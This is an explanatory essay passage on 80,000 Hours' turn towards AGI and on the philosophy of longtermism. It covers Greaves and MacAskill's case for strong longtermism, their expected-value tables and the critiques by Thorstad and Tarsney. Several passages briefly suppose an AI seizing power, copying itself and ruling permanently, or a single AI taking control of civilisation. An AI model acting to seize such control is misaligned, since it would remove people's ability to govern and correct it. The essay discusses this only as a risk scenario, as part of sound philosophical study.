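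The organisation's estimates of its impact are also fragile. It valued all its recorded career changes at $55.8 million, but $20 million of this came from one person, whose contribution might have been worth anything from $700,000 to $60 million.

Surveys suggest that 80,000 Hours was one of several ways into the effective altruism movement. In the 2017 Effective Altruism Survey, 94 respondents (7.2%) had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours. The figure was 13% in a Facebook poll, and the organisation's staff concluded that they had brought in between 5% and 15% of the movement's members.

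They also asked people active in the movement who had reported a career change whether 80,000 Hours was why they got involved. Of the 70 who answered, 13 called it the main reason, 25 said it had made their involvement more likely and 32 said it had played no role. People who answer such surveys already have some connection to the movement or the organisation, so they may not be typical.

80,000 Hours' staff believed they had helped turn the movement's attention from global poverty alone towards the long-term future and animal welfare, and had made work on AI a normal career choice. The claim about AI careers fits the evidence better, because most of the people they coached were already involved in effective altruism, and 80,000 Hours could show them which jobs existed and introduce them to employers.

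Open Philanthropy made its first grant to 80,000 Hours in 2017 and supplied half of that year's funding. The grant may have reinforced the emphasis on AI, but it can't explain the original ranking, which came a year earlier.

### The decision to concentrate on AI

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its new effort into helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost all mental tasks. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the staff said that their values had not changed, but that they thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They also thought there was limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms were settled.

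80,000 Hours would keep its existing articles on other problems online, but would publish very little new material unless it helped the arrival of AGI go well. It would do almost no research on careers unrelated to AI, and would do less to build the effective altruism movement. The staff acknowledged that other problems would become more neglected as a result, and pointed readers to groups such as Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good.

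*80,000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a post by a newcomer to the movement, called the change potentially justified but objected to how little say the community had in it. Another reader worried about people who first come to effective altruism through global health or animal welfare, and suggested setting up a separate organisation for AI careers. A Forum user, untanglerfish, asked 80,000 Hours to commit publicly to returning to the broader approach if AI investment fell below a stated level or models failed a chosen test by 2030. The staff had said only that they would work out which signs should make them reconsider. A stated test would have let people in other fields hold the staff to that.

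Replying for 80,000 Hours to a critic of the new strategy, Arden Koehler agreed that more research comparing causes would be welcome, and that it is hard to stay open-minded while pursuing one aim with enough focus. But Todd, the co-founder, thinks the organisation was too slow to recommend AI more strongly after the release of ChatGPT.

By late 2026, the staff of 80,000 Hours were directly advising most readers of *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* to seriously consider dropping what they were doing to work on the problem. They make exceptions for people who can't change careers now, are much better suited to another problem or find the arguments unconvincing. They put the chance that rising temperatures cause human extinction at less than one in a million, and note that climate change already attracts hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

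The number of people working on AI safety has grown along with its funding. In the general article from about 2017, the staff counted around 20 people doing full-time technical research on it, and said they might switch to another issue if resources for reducing existential risks grew a hundredfold. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, from 2026, puts the number working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000. A fiftyfold increase would lower the neglectedness score by more than three points, so the case for ranking AI first now depends more on how soon the staff expect AGI and how dangerous they think it will be.

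## What does "longtermism" mean, and what is the case for its strong form?

By 2017 Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours had both made AI a priority, and many effective altruists cared a great deal about the far future, but they had no good name for this concern. They usually spoke of "people interested in x-risk reduction", where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. Ord was writing a book on the subject, which made finding a name more urgent. He and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith began leading discussions about better terms, and in October 2017 MacAskill proposed "longtermism".

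In a 2019 EA Forum post, MacAskill criticised the old phrase, existential risk reduction, as clumsy jargon. He also said that reducing a risk is a double negative, which is less inspiring than wanting the future to go well, and that many people took "existential risk" to mean only extinction.

His other reason was that people can care about existential risk without caring much about the far future, and vice versa. Someone who thinks extinction is likely this century, and that the risk is fairly easy to reduce, might work to prevent it just for the sake of people alive today. Someone else might care about the next million years but prefer to improve people's values, or to design good political institutions before bad ones become permanent.

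In 2017, MacAskill defined longtermism ambitiously, as the view that the value of what we do today depends most of all on how it affects the very long-run future. This is close to the main thesis of Beckstead's dissertation.

### A weaker definition

In the 2019 post, MacAskill proposed using "longtermism" for something weaker, a particular concern that the long run goes well. He proposed "strong longtermism" for the view that the long run should concern us most, and "very strong longtermism" for the view that it matters overwhelmingly.

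One reason was that he expected the weaker claim to appeal to much of the public, including policymakers and business leaders, whereas even supporters of the strong claim found it unintuitive. He also thought that longtermists would get most of what they wanted if society treated the long-run future as one important priority. He noted that environmentalists and feminists had succeeded without claiming that their cause was always the most important one.

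MacAskill still wanted the word to exclude some views. His trial definition included the claim that future people matter just as much as people alive today. Some readers suggested saying only that future people matter, but he pointed out that economists who discount future wellbeing by 1.5% a year could accept that too. At that rate, a person living 1,000 years from now counts about one three-millionth as much as someone alive today.

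In November 2021 he settled on a shorter definition, that making the far future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". Strong longtermism is the view that it is *the* key priority. The shorter definition leaves out the claim about equality, but *Introduction to longtermism* includes it in the usual case for the weaker view: future people matter equally, there could be very many of them, and our actions may predictably affect how well their lives go.

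The change of definition is easy to miss. In *'Longtermism'*, Steele (2022) dates the word to 2017 but gives it the meaning MacAskill chose four years later.

### Is the modest definition misleading?

Torres's *Selling "longtermism"* (2022) argues that MacAskill chose the weaker definition essentially for marketing reasons. MacAskill had written in 2019 that he was most sympathetic to the stronger view and thought it "probably right". Torres thinks the pleasant associations of long-term thinking hide a radical ideology, in which our descendants settle the universe and create enormous numbers of digital people. Torres would have preferred the name "potentialism". The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* also treats the strong claim as the real one. It describes longtermism in its purest form as the view that our highest duty is to make humanity's survival and expansion through space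 more likely.

Torres is right that MacAskill considered how people would receive the definition, but some longtermists do hold only the weaker view. Ord has said he doesn't consider himself a proponent of strong longtermism, at least as Greaves and MacAskill first defined it. He compares longtermists to environmentalists, who care deeply about the environment but not only about that. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* adds that longtermists need not accept total utilitarianism or want to settle space, though some have reasons to do both.

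Supporters defended the strong claim openly. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, argues for it in *The Long View*, a book of essays on policy and philanthropy.

The critics have a better case about how people use the word. Greaves and Tarsney, for example, say they will call strong longtermism "simply longtermism", so readers can't always tell which claim an author is defending. One commenter on MacAskill's 2019 post had foreseen a related problem, that people might make ambitious claims about influencing the far future and then fall back on the modest definition when challenged.

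### The strong thesis

The best-known defence of strong longtermism is *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a paper by MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves, written at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In the first version (2019), they wrote that when evaluating actions we can often begin by ignoring their effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and that short-run effects were "little more than tie-breakers".

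The revised paper, Greaves and MacAskill's *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), omits the remark about tie-breakers and defines the thesis more carefully. Its axiological form is about which options are best. In the most important decisions people face today:

- any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future
- any such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

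The deontic form holds that in those same decisions, people ought to choose an option with both of these features.

The far future begins about a century after the decision. The decisions are about how a society or a donor should spend money that could go to any cause, and which career to choose. If one grant does 10 units of good this century and none later, and another does 1 unit this century and 1,000 later, a donor could find the better grant by looking only at the later effects. Greaves and MacAskill claim only that the second grant does far more good, not that the first does little.

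To defend the thesis, they need at least one way of spending money that does much more expected good in the far future than the best alternative does in the near future. They use bed nets to represent the best near-term spending, leaving out any long-run effects the nets might have. At about $4,000 per life saved, $100 saves 0.025 lives.

### Effects that last

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of many decisions may fade, or become impossible to predict, within a few generations. But they think an action can have lasting effects if it changes which "persistent state" the world enters, meaning a condition that would probably last for an extremely long time.

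Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Rule by a superintelligence could be another. An AI might take power, or a dictator might use AI to crush all opposition and then leave control to a system that shared the dictator's goals. Such an AI could copy itself and would never grow old, so its rule might last as long as civilisation.

### How many people are still to come?

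Greaves and MacAskill take six scenarios from a report by Toby Newberry. In each, the number of future lives is the number of centuries multiplied by the number of lives per century:

| Where people live | Without digital minds | With digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| The solar system | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| The Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |

The smallest figure comes from assuming 10 billion lives per century for 10,000 centuries, or a million years, which is about how long a typical mammal species lasts.

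The largest scenarios dominate any average of how many people will live in the future. A 0.01% chance that biological people fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill consider 10^24 a reasonable minimum and use it as their main estimate. Because they don't want the argument to depend on tiny chances of huge populations, they also use a low estimate of 10^18 and a restricted estimate of 10^14, which excludes digital minds and life beyond the Earth.

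### What $100 could achieve

Greaves and MacAskill estimate how many lives, or how much equivalent value, $100 would save in expectation:

| Spending | Main estimate (10^24) | Low estimate (10^18) | Restricted estimate (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's past tracking of asteroids | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
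| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bed nets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

For the remaining asteroids, they start from a 1 in 150 million chance that one at least 10 kilometres across hits the Earth in the next century. They assume a 1% chance that such an impact would cause extinction, and that advance warning would reduce that danger by a twentieth. Finding these asteroids would cost up to $1.2 billion. For pandemics, they assume a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction over the century, and that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce that risk by 1%.

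The AI figure takes four steps:

1. The chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century is 0.1%, or 10^-3. Greaves and MacAskill consider this highly conservative, because experts tend to say 1% to 10%.
2. Spending $1 billion carefully would prevent 1% of these catastrophes, which lowers the risk by 10^-3 × 10^-2 = 10^-5.
3. A billion dollars is 10 million lots of $100, so each lot lowers the risk by 10^-5 / 10^7 = 10^-12.
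4. On the restricted estimate, this saves 10^-12 × 10^14 = 100 lives, at $1 each.

That is 4,000 times better than bed nets. AI work can still be better than bed nets even if the first two steps are far too optimistic. On the restricted estimate, spending $1 billion would need to reduce the risk by only about one in 400 million to match them.

If only the eight billion people alive today count, lowering the risk by 10^-5 saves 80,000 lives at $12,500 each, about three times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. If the risk is 1% instead of 0.1%, the cost falls to $1,250 per life, and AI work is again cheaper than bed nets.

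The asteroid figures rest on the best evidence, but finding the remaining asteroids is more cost-effective than bed nets only on the two larger estimates of how many future lives there will be. AI work is easily more cost-effective than bed nets on all three estimates, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for this. They reply that a sceptic would need very pessimistic figures. If there will be 10^14 future lives, the risk from AI is 0.001%, and spending a billion dollars removes only 0.001% of that risk, then $100 would save 0.001 lives. They think it unreasonable to accept all three assumptions at once.

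Greaves and MacAskill are less sure about individual donors. By the same figures, a donor who gives $10,000 lowers the risk by only one in ten billion. Governments and individuals routinely guard against one-in-a-million dangers, but people seldom act on chances as small as the donor's. They tentatively conclude that the donor should still go by expected value, because people's intuitions about tiny probabilities are unreliable.

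### Changing the moral theory

Greaves and MacAskill assume total utilitarianism in these calculations, then consider how their case changes under other views. Aversion to risk seems to strengthen it, because the money goes towards preventing catastrophes. Giving extra weight to the worse off makes little difference.

Person-affecting views are a greater difficulty, because on these views the loss of happy future people doesn't make extinction worse. But a superintelligence that took over might create a huge population, perhaps mostly of conscious AIs, whose lives could go well or badly. On most person-affecting views, it is still better if those lives go well. Pessimists who think the future will contain more bad than good may not want to prevent extinction, but they too have reason to improve a civilisation that will exist anyway.

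AI therefore has a role in the argument that asteroid tracking can't fill. The reply also makes strong longtermism depend on further guesses, such as whether digital minds can suffer and whether present work on AI can improve their lives. Greaves and MacAskill don't estimate how much of the AI risk comes from futures of this kind.

Their argument fails with a pure discount rate, even the 1% a year that the 2019 version uses as an example. At that rate, in an endless future of equally good years, everything after the first century would be worth less than 60% as much as that century. (The 2019 version gives "about one third", which is closer to the later years' share of the total.) Greaves and MacAskill note that nearly all moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting.

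### From what is best to what people ought to do

Many people believe that they are often free to do less than the most good possible. A parent may save their own child instead of two strangers, for example. Greaves and MacAskill therefore need another argument to reach the deontic thesis, which they call the stakes-sensitivity argument:

1. If the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly minor and no serious moral rule stands in the way, people ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
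2. The most important decisions people face today meet these conditions.
3. So in those decisions, people ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

By the axiological thesis, the options that are close to the best overall are also close to the best for the far future.

Greaves and MacAskill support the first premise by pointing out that most people reject Immanuel Kant's view that one mustn't lie even to save a friend's life. People also accept that in wartime they may have to give up luxuries or live apart from their families. The premise leaves room for absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on torture. Greaves and MacAskill deny that their view could justify atrocities, partly because some other action would nearly always do about as much long-term good.

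The second premise is most plausible for someone who has already decided how much to give, since switching to another charity requires little sacrifice and breaks no moral rule. It is less clear how much people or governments should give in total. Greaves and MacAskill don't settle this, but they think rich societies are far from the limit of what morality could require.

Some philosophers would reject the first premise because they think a tiny benefit to each of a vast number of people can't outweigh a large benefit to one. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a person may have a duty to vote, or to fight in a just war, even though doing so barely improves anyone else's prospects. They concede a weakness in this reply. A donor deciding between present and future people may have to give up a chance to save many identified people, and nobody in these examples does.

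### The Global Priorities Institute and later work

The Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018 to study philosophical and economic questions that matter to people trying to do the most good. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt credits it with building a community of academics in this field under Greaves, its founding director. Open Philanthropy supported the institute as part of its work on global catastrophic risks, and this support included two grants totalling about $3.1 million.

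Its researchers also wrote some of the main criticisms of longtermism, including Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* and several papers by David Thorstad. The institute closed at the end of July 2025.

The main scholarly collection is now Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a free volume from Oxford University Press with chapters by supporters and critics. It includes Greaves and MacAskill's paper and, later in the same part, three critical chapters on the deontic thesis.

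In another chapter, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard case supports only "minimal longtermism". On this view, philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should direct far more resources towards reducing existential risks from technology. The far future might have no bearing on most other decisions, and reducing these risks might stop being a priority once the world spent, say, 2% of its income on them.

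"Expansive longtermism" goes much further, implying that far-future effects matter most in nearly every decision, and would still do so even if more than half of the world's income went towards improving the far future. Greaves and Tarsney consider the arguments for this view much more speculative. They add that if reducing technological risks is the only good way to improve the far future, it would be more informative to say that those risks matter most.

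## Do the estimates behind longtermism hold up?

Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate for AI safety work is $1 per life, compared with $4,000 for bed nets. They get it by multiplying a small reduction in this century's risk by 10^14 future lives. The estimate holds only if humanity, having survived this century, would survive about 10,000 more.

### If every century is dangerous

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, tests this assumption in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He starts with a simple model that he credits to Ord. In this model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing after extinction has any value.

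The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

(Multiplying the series by 1 − r removes its first term, so r times the total must equal v(1 − r).)

If the risk of extinction is 20% a century, the future is worth 0.8/0.2 = 4 centuries. If it is 0.01%, the future is worth 0.9999/0.0001 = 9,999 centuries. Many of the people most worried about extinction put the risk closer to 20%, at least for this century. Ord puts it at one in six, and the median answer at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes was 19%.

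Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the expected future after it, or v/r in total. The project is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk starts at 20% or 0.01%, and even eliminating it is worth only one century.

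Halving a large risk is presumably harder than halving a small one, so it may be fairer to compare equal cuts in percentage points. A higher risk then weakens the case for working to reduce it. Cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth a century if the risk is 0.01%, but only 1/2,000 of a century if it is 20%.

The value of a one-point cut in this century's risk falls because the model assumes that later centuries are as dangerous as this one. If only this century were dangerous, the cut would be worth the same however high the present risk was.

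The model can be applied to Greaves and MacAskill's own figures for AI, in which $1 billion lowers this century's risk by one in 100,000 and ten billion people live in each century:

| Risk in each later century | Expected lives from surviving this century | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| None for a million years | 10^14 | $1 |
| 0.1% | 10^13 | $10 |
| 1% | 10^12 | $100 |
| 20% | 5 × 10^10 | $2,000 |

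At a constant risk of 20%, AI safety work still costs half as much per life as bed nets, but it no longer has a 4,000-fold advantage. If $1 billion achieved only a third as much as Greaves and MacAskill guess, bed nets would cost less per life.

Thorstad also allows for later centuries being better or more populous than this one. Suppose their value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century from now is worth 100 times as much as the present one. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth as much as 4.5 centuries like this one if risk stays at 20% per century, and about 50,000 if it stays at 0.2%. Growth therefore adds much more to the value of cutting risk when humanity is likely to survive long enough to benefit from it.

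### Three mistakes in the arithmetic

Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) applies similar reasoning to particular estimates. It begins with Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives, which requires lowering the total risk over a billion years by one in 100 million. If the risk is the same every century, it must be below about 1.8 in a million for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many longtermists think today's risk is around 100,000 times higher. Thorstad concludes that Bostrom has described an enormous reduction in risk as a tiny one.

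*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* uses the example of a much safer world to illustrate the problem. Even if the chance of extinction were only 0.001% every thousand years, humanity would have less than a 0.005% chance of surviving for a billion years.

This criticism is strong against anyone who expects the risk to stay roughly constant, but much weaker against Beckstead, who thought humanity had at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years. If he is right, lowering this century's risk by one in a million raises the chance of lasting that long by about 10^-6 × 10^-2 = 10^-8, which is the size of the reduction Bostrom needed.

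Another mistake is to ignore dangers that a project doesn't address. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved if spending $250 billion cut the risk of biological extinction by 1%. Their figures ranged from 12.5 cents to $1,600, depending on how likely such catastrophes are. Thorstad recalculated the cost assuming that the total risk is 20% a century and that the spending reduces biological risk only in this century. His figures ranged from $250 to $3.1 million. He estimates that the best global health programmes cost about $100 per year of life saved.

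The third mistake Thorstad describes concerns population. Longtermists usually estimate future population from how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support, while demographers estimate it from how many children people will have. The world's birth rate has fallen from over five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if it settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. With 30 billion future lives instead of 10^14, the AI work in the table would cost about $3,300 per life even if there were no further risk of extinction.

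Birth rates could recover if groups that have many children become a larger share of the population, or if technology makes raising children easier. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling quickly even in the groups where they are highest, and that washing machines and shorter working hours did not stop the decline.

These are reasonable doubts about the next few centuries, but nobody can forecast birth rates for a million years. Even a 1% chance that ten billion people live in each of the next 10,000 centuries would add 10^12 expected lives, more than 30 times the demographers' total. Digital minds wouldn't depend on human birth rates, and Thorstad accepts that his argument makes them more important to the longtermist case.

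### Will the danger pass?

Someone who thinks the risk is high today can still expect a long future if they also expect the risk to fall soon and stay low. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous period the "time of perils". He imagined that many civilisations invent technologies powerful enough to destroy them, but only some learn to control these technologies in time.

Thorstad calculates what a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth in this case. He assumes a risk of 20% a century until the danger passes. The table gives the value in centuries of human life:

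| Length of the dangerous period | 1% risk per century afterwards | 0.1% afterwards | 0.01% afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |

If the risk never fell, the same cut would be worth 0.1 centuries. Cutting risk is therefore very valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the period after it is very safe. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. It makes sense for the one whose danger lasts only a weekend to do almost anything to survive, but the one who faces it for a year is so unlikely to survive that it makes more sense to enjoy the time left.

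The risk might fall this far if humanity became wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope. Ord thinks civilisation as a whole could become more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad doubts that such changes would be large enough. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to act for everybody, it would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction, but cutting the risk from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction. Persson and Savulescu (2024) add in *On the prospects of longtermism* that concern for distant generations is unlikely to become permanent while people remain partial to themselves and those close to them.

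Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. A sensible society would therefore move more workers and research into safety, and the risk might rise for a while before falling towards zero. Economists have proposed a similar curve for pollution.

Thorstad has several doubts about Aschenbrenner's argument. Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of the risk, but most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids from the Earth could be used to steer them towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country has an incentive to leave the expense to others.

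Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but perhaps not from hostile AI or engineered diseases. People a century ago could hardly have imagined the dangers that most worry us now, so later centuries may bring new ones.

Thorstad leaves out the argument that AI will end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. He says the argument raises questions that a paper is too short to deal with. The omission is serious because Greaves and MacAskill's best example of a lasting state, apart from extinction, is rule by a superintelligence. If such a system could also keep civilisation safe, AI would be both a major danger this century and the most likely reason for later centuries to be safe. Work on AI would then be worth far more than the constant-risk model implies.

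But AI might not make the world safer. Several competing systems could create new weapons faster than defences, and a single system with permanent control could itself be the catastrophe. The argument holds only if an AI is powerful enough to prevent every other disaster and also governs well, and nobody has good evidence of how likely that is.

A longtermist doesn't have to be confident that the danger will pass, though. A commenter on Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* gave this at least a 5% chance, mentioning space settlement and AI as possible routes. The commenter imagined ten centuries with a 10% risk each, followed by a risk of one in a million, and used Bostrom's population of one billion. Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by one part in 100 million. If the risk stayed at 10% for ever, the project would save ten lives in expectation. In the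 commenter's scenario it would save about 390,000, and a 5% chance of that scenario is still worth about 19,000. (The comment itself gives higher totals.)

This is a good reply. The constant-risk model greatly reduces the value of preventing extinction only for somebody nearly certain that the risk will never fall very low. Thorstad's work shows that the largest figures from Bostrom and from Greaves and MacAskill depend on an optimistic forecast about later centuries, but not that the forecast is too unlikely to matter.

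### Does our influence fade faster than the stakes grow?

The effects of an action today may fade even if civilisation lasts. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that no reasonable person would act on forecasts reaching more than a few centuries ahead. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2020) lists some evidence for this pessimism. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell to little better than chance about five years ahead. Researchers have no good collection of forecasts that looked more than a century ahead. Societies may also be chaotic, so that small differences now lead to large and unpredictable ones later.

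A longtermist needs an effect that is predictable, lasting and good. Some distant effects are easy to predict but make no difference to anybody's life. For example, someone who points a laser at the sky knows roughly where its light will be in a billion years.

In the published version of the paper, Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would give people 10,000 more years of healthy life. The alternative is to reduce the risk that humanity dies out within the next thousand years. Its value is:

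p × the sum, over all later years t, of (the value of civilisation in year t) × e^(−rt)

Here p is the increase in the chance of surviving the thousand years, and r is the yearly rate of events that cancel the benefit. Such an event might be a later catastrophe that would have destroyed civilisation anyway, or the arrival of another civilisation that would have replaced ours if we had died out. The factor e^(−rt) is the probability that no such event has happened by year t.

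Tarsney deliberately chose a very low value for p, the amount by which spending a million dollars raises humanity's chance of survival. He supposed that a thousand years of work by all of humanity would raise that chance by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10^-14. 80,000 Hours' guess that $100 billion could lower the risk by one point implies a value five million times higher.

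He then considered two futures. In one, people spread through space in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people around each star. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. In the other, six billion people stay on the Earth. The table gives the value of reducing extinction risk as a multiple of the value of the health programmes:

| Yearly rate of cancelling events | People settle space | People stay on the Earth |
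|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |

An exponential decline eventually overtakes cubic growth, but if r is small, this happens only after the benefits have become enormous. Reducing extinction risk is the better option if people settle space and r is below about 1 in 7,400 a year. If people stay on Earth, r has to be below about 1 in 80 million a year.

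Thorstad thinks the settlement model has civilisation expand too fast. He assumes that each new colony needs about a thousand years to grow before its people want to move on, and that stars are about five light years apart. Civilisation would then expand at 0.5% of the speed of light instead of 10%. At that speed, the longtermist project would be the better choice only if the risk were below about 0.15% a century, instead of about 1.3%.

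Less pessimistic assumptions make the longtermist project look much better. If $1 million lowered the risk by one in ten billion, and a larger population or better lives made life on Earth 100 times as valuable, the project would be the better option even without space settlement, as long as r was below 0.6% a year.

Tarsney thinks it is a mistake to choose a single value for each of these inputs, because they are all so uncertain. He gives space settlement at least a one-in-1,000 chance. If it happens, he gives r at least a one-in-1,000 chance of being one in a million or lower. At those minimums, the project has a one-in-a-million chance of being 47 million times as good as the health programmes, which makes it about 47 times as good in expectation.

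Anyone who simply maximises expected value should therefore accept the longtermist conclusion, even with Tarsney's very low value for p. But with these inputs, the $1 million has a 2 × 10^-14 chance of making any difference, and nearly all the value comes from a scenario with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. People who reject fanaticism can reasonably refuse to act on such odds. With more hopeful inputs, Tarsney thinks the decisive probabilities might be around one in 100 million, and then refusing looks less reasonable.

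His results also shorten the period that matters to the decision. If r is one in 100,000, about 99% of the expected benefit comes within a million years. That is still a very long time, but it makes Bostrom's figures for billions of years irrelevant.

### Can anyone tell whether the effects are good?

Tarsney assumes that people can at least roughly estimate an action's effects. Proponents of the cluelessness objection deny this. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that ordinary actions have vast consequences that nobody can foresee. Driving down a particular street might delay a couple by a minute and so change which child they have, and that child's descendants might include a tyrant or a great scientist.

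Greaves answered part of this in 2016. In a case like the drive, there is no more reason to expect a tyrant than a scientist, so the possibilities cancel out and the driver can ignore them. She thought the difficulty was much more serious when there are real reasons on both sides. Bed nets may change population growth, economic development and politics, and people can plausibly argue that each change is good or bad for later generations. There is no obvious reason for those arguments to cancel out.

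An invented example shows the consequences for expected value. Suppose a project does 10 units of good now, and will later do either 1,000 units of good or 1,000 units of harm. If the chance of the good result is 50%, the later effects cancel out and the project is worth 10 units. But suppose the evidence supports only a range of 45% to 55%. The later effects are then worth anything from −100 to +100, and the whole project is worth between −90 and 110.

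Mogensen argued in *Maximal cluelessness* that this uncertainty may undermine effective altruists' usual rankings. One plausible rule for such cases allows people to choose any option unless some alternative is better on every reasonable set of probabilities. Under that rule, a donor who cares only about doing the most good might be permitted to give to a charity that grants wishes to sick children instead of one that distributes bed nets.

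Longtermists have hoped that preventing extinction would avoid this problem. A donor may not know what people will do in 10,000 years, but can identify present dangers and may reasonably think the future is worth having. Thorstad doubts that this avoids the problem. If the best-known estimates left out three important considerations, they may well have left out others, and nobody knows whether those would raise or lower the result.

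It is uncertain whether work on AI risk in particular does more good than harm. Research that makes AI systems more reliable may also lead companies to deploy them sooner, or help a government use them to control its citizens. Supporters of the research can answer that it makes people less likely to lose control of AI, and this may well be the larger effect. But to rank the research above other uses of money, they have to estimate its net effect.

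Persson and Savulescu argue that an action's unintended effects tend to be harmful, because it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. Tarsney considers whether a long-lived civilisation might drift between good and bad conditions, which would make its survival worth almost nothing on average. He thinks this would require an improbably close balance between the good and bad periods.

Cluelessness would defeat strong longtermism if it applied to every available action. Strong longtermism requires some options to be clearly better for the far future than others, and a larger future population doesn't strengthen the case if nobody knows whether an action's effects on it are good. But bed nets wouldn't automatically be the best choice, because their long-run effects are unknown too. A donor would also need a reason to set those effects aside.

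Many people think there is a reason to favour saving a child now over trying to benefit the far future, because saving the child is a definite good and the far-future benefits are guesswork. The usual reply is that people have to choose anyway, and a careful guess about the far future is better than none. Philosophers have not settled whether a rational person must always turn such a guess into a precise probability, so the charge of guesswork remains the most serious unanswered objection to the estimates.

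### Has anyone improved the far future?

There is no confirmed case of somebody deliberately improving the world thousands of years ahead. Tarsney found it hard to think of anyone who had correctly predicted the effects of their own choices even over centuries. His one possible exception is the founders of family fortunes, who may have foreseen some of the effects on their distant heirs.

The lack of a track record isn't surprising, since nobody has had time to check and a prevented extinction leaves nothing to observe. NASA's tracking of large asteroids is probably the best example of useful work, because astronomers can measure how many they have found. But the tracking has so far mostly shown that the danger was small. The lack of a track record is a good reason to be less confident in any estimate of what $1 billion achieves, but it isn't evidence that the money achieves nothing.

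In December 2025, effective altruists debated online why longtermism seemed to have produced so few projects of its own. A critic looked for a project that was promising, practical, new since the word appeared in 2017, and not already worth doing for people alive now. None of the main candidates passed:

- Economic growth and moral progress are old aims, and they benefit present people too.
- Space settlement can wait, as Bostrom's argument about delay implies.
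- "Patient philanthropy" means investing money for a century or more so that later donors have much more to give. Over 500 years, the critic argued, such funds could grow to own 40% or more of society's wealth, which nobody would tolerate.
- Efforts to prevent extinction are valuable, but Bostrom and others had made the case for them long before 2017.

Several people objected to the date because a word often comes later than the idea it names. Bostrom's 2003 argument was longtermist, though it didn't use the word. One of them compared the situation to drugs that doctors first used for diabetes and later found effective against obesity. The drugs weren't new, but the discovery gave a different group of people a reason to take them.

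Another participant pointed out that a theory can matter without producing new projects if it changes how people rank existing ones. For example, longtermism changes where the money goes if a donor would prefer global health when counting only present people, but prefers preventing pandemics when future people are included. The critic accepted that doubling the asteroid defence budget for the sake of future generations would count as a longtermist result, but replied that the arguments for doing so were already well known.

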